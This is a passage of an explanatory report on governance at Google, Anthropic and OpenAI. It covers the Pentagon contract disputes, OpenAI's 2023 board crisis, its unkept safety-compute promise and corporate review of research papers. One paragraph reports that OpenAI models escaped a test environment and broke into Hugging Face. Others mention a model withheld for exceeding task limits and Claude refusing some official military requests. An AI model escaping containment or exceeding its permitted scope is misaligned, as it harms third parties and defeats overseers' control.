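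A DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously thought current models were too large and slow to run inside a weapon such as a drone. He worried about the precedent, since Google will find it hard to tighten the terms once its models are more capable. Staff also cannot see what happens on a classified network, so they would not know if the military ignored the "should not" clause. Google can still turn down work before it signs a contract. Turner reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, which he counts in the company's favour.

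### Turner's attempt to stop the agreement

Turner spent about two months trying to prevent the deal and resigned after Google signed it. The account of what happened inside the company comes mostly from him, and he was a participant with a strong view.

He assumed that Google could cope with losing a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few famous ones, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, as had Hassabis and DeepMind. About 250 colleagues joined a petition asking Dean to intervene. In March, Dean and other researchers at Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The *New York Times* reported that the brief had made some officials warier of relying on Google.

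Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contracts of this kind. It would have forbidden the profiling of whole populations and autonomous targeting without human control, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A review body under the chief scientist would have advised on each contract. Management could have overruled its advice, but would have had to disclose this in a yearly report to the company's AI staff. Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the body. Hassabis asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received an evaluation. Senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal, but he learned from a chat group late one night that it had signed one.

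Turner infers from the weak terms that nobody as senior as Dean had threatened to leave. But the terms could have been just as weak if someone had threatened to leave and Pichai had not given in. Dean left Google in August, but no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon. Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms he proposed, so his proposal might only have lost Google the contract. He thinks Google should have been willing to lose it.

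Google did not answer Nolan's request for comment. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the American military and would continue to, and it has said it believes AI needs appropriate human oversight. According to Turner, Hassabis answered the idea of a review body by saying that he doubts a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis and prefers to have trusted people involved when Google decides. Turner objects that these people would face the same crisis while holding company shares, feeling loyal to colleagues and having no duty to explain themselves. The April agreement supports Turner, since Hassabis's involvement in the decision produced no binding limit that outsiders can find. His involvement might have prevented something worse, but outsiders can't check that.

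### Why staff pressure worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against classified military work before the agreement became public. The total later reached about a thousand, according to a researcher who spoke to Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven. The Maven petition had thousands of signatures. Nolan told *Fortune* that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that they once used to organise. Google also never clearly told its staff that it was negotiating, so some did not know there was anything to oppose.

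These explanations are plausible, but giving in to the staff had also become riskier. In 2018 Google could satisfy them by letting one contract lapse. By April 2026 it had seen the Pentagon punish Anthropic for refusing the same terms, and most of its competitors had accepted them. In an internal memo, Turner had predicted that Google would sign because of its many government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases. For a petition to succeed, the embarrassment it caused would have had to worry Google more than the government did.

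Some DeepMind staff in London are trying to regain their influence through a union. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in May, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. Google correctly pointed out that the staff as a whole had not voted. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the organisers want Google to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of its AI, restore the deleted promise, create an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

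Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. At the start of December the full ballot had not yet been held. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), it will cover 1,200 people and be decided by a simple majority of those who vote. Google's legal position is that a union may bargain over matters such as hours and holiday but not over which contracts the company accepts. If that is right, the organisers could win the ballot and still have no formal say over military work.

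Staff might gain influence in another way, because DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and would be expensive to lose. Sofia Liguori, who resigned in October over military work and disclosed a contract clause forbidding criticism of the company, thinks staff should have gone on strike. One current researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had always meant making controversial projects too costly to continue.

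### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic did not object to military work as such. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers, and the company built a version called Claude Gov for national security. In September 2025 the department insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in its court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it agreed to drop every restriction except two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The first did not protect foreigners, and the second still let Claude help a person who chose the targets. Google's 2018 list had been stricter on both points.

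Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatened Americans' privacy. In late February the Pentagon gave the company a few days to accept the terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security.

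On 4 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws. The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Hegseth had at first claimed that contractors must stop using Claude even for unrelated business, which could have cost Anthropic many of its largest customers. He dropped that claim, though Turner thinks it had already made companies nervous. The penalty was serious, but Anthropic could still sell to other federal agencies and to private customers.

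### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's best argument is that authority over war and surveillance belongs to the president and Congress, because voters elect them and Congress writes the laws that govern both. If a company can forbid a lawful operation because it disapproves, an unelected executive such as Amodei has a veto over national defence, and the next executive may have worse judgement or a commercial motive. An army that depends on a few AI suppliers has good reason to worry about this.

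The Pentagon also made the practical argument that a commander who relies on a model like Claude cannot be certain it will do a lawful task when he needs it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the government, notes that Claude had refused some official requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence.

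Both arguments justify buying from someone else, which the Pentagon was free to do and did, but they are weaker as a defence of the blacklisting. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and was not trying to restrict how the military used other companies' products, and suppliers routinely decline work they dislike. An appeal to elected lawmakers is also less convincing where they have not yet considered the question, as with AI that builds profiles from purchased data. It would be better for Congress to settle these limits than for Anthropic or Hegseth, but until it acts, "any lawful use" mostly means whatever the department decides.

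### The court cases

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and has so far won one case and lost the other. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under a law that narrowly defines a supply chain risk as an adversary who might sabotage government systems. She found that the department had violated the company's right to free speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her conclusion that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

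On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a broader law covering anyone who could disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the technology. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing national security work, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what Anthropic does, not on its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

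On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling. It argues that the majority read a law aimed at hostile foreigners so broadly that it could apply to any government contractor, and that Hegseth skipped the required notice and chance to respond. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude.

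### When the government penalises restraint

In the game between two companies, a legal penalty was one possible way to make rushing unattractive. Here the government instead penalized the company that held back and gave contracts to those that did not. If the September ruling stands, the next company to consider refusing will know that it can be penalized whatever its motives.

Anthropic held its position, which shows that a company can keep a promise under heavy pressure. It probably helped that the promise was two specific limits in a contract, which its leaders could not abandon unnoticed. Google had removed its list of banned uses fourteen months before it signed, when no particular contract was publicly at stake, so by April 2026 it had no written ban left to break. But Google also had more government business to lose and had seen the consequences of refusing, so the comparison does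 not prove that its leaders cared less.

Anthropic's sacrifice did not keep AI out of the uses the company objected to, because the Pentagon could turn to at least six other suppliers. Turner thinks that if Google had also refused, it might have encouraged the rest of the industry to resist, though he concedes that xAI would still have supplied the Pentagon.

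## OpenAI's board and internal safety teams

According to Turner, Demis Hassabis doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. OpenAI's board had far more power than the review body Turner proposed for Google. In November 2023 its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him had left the board.

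### What the non-profit could do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its board had a duty to put the safety of humanity above the company's success, according to a *New Yorker* extract in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and capped their profits. The non-profit's board stayed in control and could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors. Microsoft invested billions of dollars but had no vote on the board. OpenAI warned investors in writing that they would be wise to think of their money as a donation.

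Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors could not replace directors who gave up too much profit. In principle, the directors could therefore have stopped a lucrative product for being dangerous without losing their seats.

But the directors depended on the executives to tell them what was going on. Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, later testified that she had believed the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that the structure worked only if its leaders kept the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an example from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's 2026 investigation for the *New Yorker*. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. Altman briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning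 it, and McCauley found out from an employee who took her aside as she left the meeting.

### The dispute over "Decoding Intentions"

Another director, Helen Toner, worked at a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security. In October 2023 the centre published *Decoding Intentions*, which she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that will hurt the sender if it breaks its word. A company loses nothing by saying it cares about safety, so outsiders learn little when it does. If it holds back a finished product, it gives up money, so they have more reason to believe it.

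Toner and her co-authors compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for months before release and published a system card about its dangers, but they thought the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed these efforts and set off a rush among rivals. They credited Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have caused by holding back its own chatbot until others had released similar products.

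Altman complained to Toner and told colleagues that the paper had damaged OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work. She later said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

The chief executive's complaint about the paper had some merit. Criticism from a director carries unusual weight, regulators might quote it, and she could have raised the matter with him first. But her evidence was public, and as a director she had a duty to the non-profit's mission, which OpenAI's reputation served only up to a point. If her account is right, he tried to remove one of the few people with legal power over him because she had written that a competitor was more careful.

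### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo (who ran the website Quora) and Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI's chief scientist) voted to dismiss him. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who lost his position as chairman and resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily.

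Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the directors resigned, and Sutskever signed their letter. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) credits Nadella with negotiating Altman's return, amid fears that the company would split. The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

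The board kept its legal power throughout. No court overruled it, and the investors could not outvote it. But even directors who cared only about safety would have had to choose between taking Altman back with a weaker board and keeping control of a company with hardly any staff, while its former employees built the same technology at Microsoft with no non-profit above them. The second outcome was arguably worse for safety, so the staff's threat to leave could work even on directors whom no investor could dismiss. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had backed Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

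The employees had several motives. Many trusted Altman, and the board had given them almost no reason to stop. They were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt.

### The evidence from the Musk trial

More of the directors' reasons came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit reached a federal court in Oakland. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman, Brockman, the company and Microsoft of betraying its non-profit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He wanted Altman and Brockman removed and about $150 billion in damages paid to an OpenAI non-profit, DW reports. Musk owned a competitor, and his lawyers had good reason to pick unflattering testimony. But lying under oath is a crime, so the witnesses' testimony is more reliable than anonymous remarks to a journalist.

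Toner testified that there was no single cause, and that the board had seen a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". In recorded evidence described in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", The Mendocino Voice reports.

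Most of this is about candour, but David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, explained why it also bears on safety. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released a model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is not evidence that the incident happened, since he was asked to assume it. But he was right about the principle, because directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot believe what they are told about safety reviews.

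### Can such a company govern itself?

Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that OpenAI had been an unusually favourable test of self-governance, because its board had a duty to the public and legal control of the company, but that the board still could not hold the chief executive to account. They concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments had to regulate, while taking care not to write rules that protected the leading companies from competition.

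Taylor and Summers rejected the two women's account in the same magazine a few days later. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Taylor and Summers added that they had found Altman forthcoming in months of close contact.

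The finding about safety is less conclusive than it seems, because Toner and McCauley's complaint was that they could not trust Altman enough to oversee him. If they were right, one would expect an investigation to find a breakdown of trust. Outsiders also cannot examine the reasoning, because the investigation produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker* article. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the investigation, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie".

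A better objection to Toner and McCauley is that they generalised from one badly handled dismissal. The directors had not prepared the staff or the investors and never properly explained their decision. Sutskever had collected about seventy pages of internal messages as evidence, but he was so afraid of Altman that he sent them to the other directors as disappearing messages. The board might have won if it had published a clear case on the first day. But if the directors had consulted widely beforehand, Altman could have rallied his supporters sooner, and preparation would not have stopped Microsoft from offering everybody a job.

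Their argument is therefore strongest when a board confronts a popular chief executive. It is weaker for smaller decisions, because few employees would resign over a committee's decision to delay a model by a month.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its task was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, mostly from specialised chips, and OpenAI also needed it to build and run its products.

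A percentage looks much easier to check than a promise about "protecting children". The base was whatever computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow with the company. But OpenAI did not explain how it would spread that amount over four years. A person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or very little until the last one. Suppose that the computing power secured by July 2023 amounted to 100 units a year. The possibilities would then include these:

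| Meaning of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

At the end of the first year, OpenAI could have claimed to be on schedule whether it had supplied 20 units or one.

Six people told Kahn that the team never came close to 20%. It received far less through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it got 1–2% of the company's computing power, and a researcher on the team said most of that was on the oldest chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work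 that made money, which the company disputes.

The 1–2% may not be a share of the July 2023 base. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled by the time of the estimate, 2% of the new total would be 4 units in the table, too little under the first two interpretations but more than enough under the third. OpenAI could also point out that it had expected "many teams to contribute", and that the four years do not end until July 2027. These defences are weak. In the announcement, OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to existing safety work on current models. It disbanded the team within a year, and an executive who thought the promise unrealistic was presumably not holding back computing power for the fourth year.

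Outsiders could not check any of this because only people inside OpenAI knew how much computing power it had secured, how much the team had used and what other work counted toward the commitment. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, or losing shares under OpenAI's exit agreements, and OpenAI did not answer his questions. If the company had promised a fixed number of chip-hours each year and let an auditor read the usage records, the auditor could have settled the dispute quickly.

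OpenAI benefited from the promise despite breaking it. Farrow and Marantz put its potential value at more than a billion dollars, and Leike called it "a pretty effective retention tool". The company got bad publicity and probably lost some researchers as a result of breaking it, but it faced no penalty.

### Where the safety teams went

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the Superalignment team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. OpenAI said it was redistributing the team's work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman thanked him and said that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They favoured testing the models under development over theoretical work on future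 ones.

The board crisis had also weakened the team. Sutskever never returned to work after it, and Kahn's sources thought he was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Five of the sources said the shortage of computing power worsened after the crisis, though another said it had existed from the start.

OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which considered the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person at most tasks) and how to prepare for them. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on the subject, resigned in October 2024, saying that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready. Other departments absorbed his team, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified at the Musk trial that its staff could look for other jobs inside OpenAI.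 She saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left. A company can therefore truthfully say that it has found places for a team's staff even when some of the team's work has ended. OpenAI dissolved another team, Mission Alignment, in early 2026, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

The fate of the Preparedness team is disputed. OpenAI set it up in 2023 to assess whether its models could contribute to catastrophes such as biological attacks, and to design safeguards. OpenAI removed the team's first head in July 2024, and his successor gave up the job the following spring. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams now shared the work, and that a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group handled all governance. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness.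 The *Financial Times* then reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and given subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. The change was reportedly part of a "streamlining" process (Dent, 2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI denied the *Financial Times* report. It told TNW that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. Both accounts describe specialists spread across the company, so the dispute is partly about whether they still form a team.

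TNW makes a fair argument for spreading the safety specialists out. A central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, whereas a specialist who works beside the engineers can get something changed. The danger is that nobody considers the risks together. One specialist might tolerate that a model is fairly good at breaking into computers, and another that it is fairly good at hiding what it is doing, even though the combination is intolerable. If all the specialists do report to Jain, somebody can still catch this. Outsiders cannot tell how much authority Jain has when a product team wants to release a model, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that October did not make it easier to trust that Jain has enough.

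### The powers that remain

OpenAI originally planned to end the non-profit's oversight. It gave up this plan after nearly a year of negotiations with the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. In October 2025 it instead became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the company's directors. But it owns only 26% of the company, and all but one of its own directors also sit on the company's board, according to Farrow and Marantz.

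The exception is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. Altman left it that September, and OpenAI made it an independent board committee that could delay releases, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports. Kolter may attend the company's board meetings and see information about its safety decisions.

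OpenAI's commitments to Delaware and California give these arrangements some outside support. The company promised that in safety and security decisions, those concerns would come before financial ones. It also had to add two independent directors to the committee, one of them a safety expert, and the attorneys general would check on the company every quarter. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, told Delaware Public Media that she would sue if she had to (*Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, 2025).

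It is hard to tell whether the committee has ever used its power. In an interview published in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter cited confidentiality and declined to say whether it had halted or changed a release. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks. Jain explained the decision, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes it to the company without mentioning the committee. Some safeguard inside OpenAI worked in that case, but the public cannot tell whether the directors were involved.

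The states have acted more visibly. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in September 2026 into an attack that July, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes his subsequent subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his allegation that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

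The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

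Bonta's announced claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition, which he could bring against a developer that had never signed an undertaking. One defendant is the foundation, which is supposed to restrain the company. The foundation's committee might not have prevented the attack even if it had been vigilant, because Kolter describes a power to delay releases, and these models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

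## Company review of research papers at Google and OpenAI

Sam Altman complained about Helen Toner's paper only after it was published. Companies can intervene much earlier in their own researchers' papers, because staff usually need approval to publish. A company can influence what outsiders learn about AI without forbidding any subject. It can ask for softer wording, delay a paper for months, or require so many approvals that researchers choose an easier topic.

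Some review is reasonable. A company may want to catch mistakes, protect trade secrets and private data, or avoid embarrassment. Suppose a researcher finds that her company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 8% of conversations. A reviewer concerned about quality will ask how she chose the conversations, and would have asked the same if she had found 0.1%. A reviewer concerned about secrecy will cut the details of how the company trained the chatbot but keep the 8% figure. A reviewer concerned about reputation will want the figure removed, or will ask her to describe it as "room for improvement".

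One reviewer may have all three motives, and people in good faith find more mistakes in papers they dislike. The best evidence would be a comparison of how a company treats flattering and unflattering papers of similar quality. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison because they don't see the drafts.

### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's research team on the ethics of AI. Gebru had made her name with a study showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. With Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others, she wrote a paper about large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft described four risks:

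- Training the models takes so much electricity and money that it mostly benefits rich organisations, while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest.
- Nobody can properly check such large collections of text, which contain racist and sexist language and underrepresent people with little internet access.
- Companies invest in models that manipulate language profitably, at the expense of research on models that might understand it or need less data.
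- Fluent text easily misleads people. In 2017 Facebook mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", which led to his arrest.

Most of this came from earlier research, and the draft had 128 references. According to Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, an academic who saw the submitted version found it "middle of the road". But the paper criticized technology central to Google's business, and some of its authors were Google employees.

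Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces accounts of what followed by Gebru and by Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research. Gebru wrote that she had told the public-relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. By her account, her manager's manager called a meeting in November at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by the 27th. Her own manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she could not learn who had written them. She sent a detailed response, and Google repeated the order.

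Vice reports that Google told Gebru she could instead take her name off the paper. She offered to do so if Google met certain conditions, including openness about the review, and said that otherwise they could agree on a date for her to leave. She also emailed a group of colleagues about Google's treatment of women and Black staff, and told them to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents made no difference.

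Google refused Timnit Gebru's conditions and emailed her that it was "accepting your resignation". Gebru posted the email, and Screenshot's *Leading AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has been fired from Google* quotes it. Gebru says that Google fired her. Her threat to leave gives Google's version some support, but she had proposed negotiating a departure date, and Google cut off her email account while she was on holiday. Her manager did not know of any resignation, according to Vice. Nearly 2,700 employees eventually signed a letter supporting her.

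### Dean's objections

Dean told staff that the authors had given Google one day to review the paper instead of the required two weeks, and that they had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. At a staff meeting the following February, he said it was also a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred", according to *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), a Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE. Gebru defended the citation.

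The largest emissions figure that MIT Technology Review describes is 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about what five cars emit in their lifetimes. If Dean meant that figure, the true one would be around three tonnes, or a twentieth of one car's lifetime emissions. An error that large would be worth correcting, but the authors could have done so quickly, and it concerned only one of their four risks. The draft also mentioned some of the work on efficiency and bias, and argued that it was not enough.

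Dean's complaint about the deadline is also partly reasonable. However, he acknowledged in his email that somebody had approved the paper for submission, and the conference was going to review it anyway. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that Google had checked his papers for sensitive material but "never for the quality of the literature review".

Reviewers worried about quality would normally sign their comments and ask for changes. An order to retract a paper based on anonymous objections looks more like an attempt to protect the company's reputation. Google could still make Dean's explanation convincing by showing that, in the same period, it ordered authors to withdraw favourable papers that arrived a day before the deadline with gaps in their references.

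Although Google could remove its employees from the paper, it could not stop a tenured professor elsewhere from publishing it, and the paper appeared in March 2021. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, lists four authors, one of them as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Mitchell said that her name came off because of a company order. In a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credited Mitchell by her real name, along with three people missing from the published list.

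### Mitchell's dismissal

Google locked Mitchell out of its network in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. The company said in a statement that she had removed "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees" from its systems (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). Mitchell had used software to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. She said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's dismissal. The employees' union was concerned that Google was retaliating.

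Google's reason deserves to be taken seriously, since most companies would object if an employee took colleagues' private data, whatever her purpose. But a company can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against a critic. To tell whether Google did so, one would need to know how it treated other employees who had moved similar files. Google did not dismiss Mitchell over a paper, but other researchers would have noticed that both leaders of the ethics team had left within three months, after disputes that began with one.

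### The "sensitive topics" review

*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a Reuters investigation carried in Insurance Journal, reports that in about June 2020 Google added a further review to its usual check for things such as trade secrets. Researchers were to consult legal, policy and public-relations staff before starting work on dozens of subjects, including China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Reuters could not establish whether the "Stochastic Parrots" paper went through this process.

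Reuters found three papers whose authors Google had asked to avoid casting its technology in a negative light:

- A paper on systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's, had included "concerns" in draft about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though he added that they should not hide from the real challenges. The published version says that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and does not credit the Google researchers.
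- In a paper on understanding foreign languages, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.
- A paper showing that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. The authors removed a discussion of how this might break the law.

Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the third paper, described the changes in an email to hundreds of colleagues. Google's lawyers had required "dangers" to become "risks" and "concerns" to become "considerations", and had cut references to Google's technology. He called these edits "deeply insidious". Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone, and said they had found some legal terms used inaccurately.

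That may explain some of the edits. "Breach", which they also cut, has a legal meaning, and a careful lawyer might want a computer scientist to avoid it. "Concerns" has no legal meaning, but a lawyer might still fear that a plaintiff would quote it in court. That fear is a fourth motive for review, somewhere between secrecy and reputation. If Google only wanted legal accuracy, its lawyers should have been just as strict about words that made its technology sound safer than it was, but Carlini described the swaps as turning negative words into neutral ones.

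Reuters learned of three altered papers, and there may be others. Google said it had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, so three are too few to show that it softened most of its research. On its website, Google promised its scientists "substantial" freedom, which is too vague a promise for anyone to show that the company broke it.

In February 2021 Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing", and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Google was already trying out a questionnaire to assess each project's risk, and said that most papers would need no extra vetting. It also put ten teams working on responsible AI under one vice-president, Marian Croak. Ghahramani told staff that Google had to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research. These changes could make review faster and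 more predictable, but Google did not announce any way for readers to see what its reviewers had changed.

### Google DeepMind's delays

Google DeepMind, formed when Google merged its two main AI laboratories in 2023, tightened its rules for a more commercial reason. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had introduced a tougher review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025), some of whom said that the company had stopped papers altogether (ITdaily, *Gemini Above All*). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to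 contribute to research.

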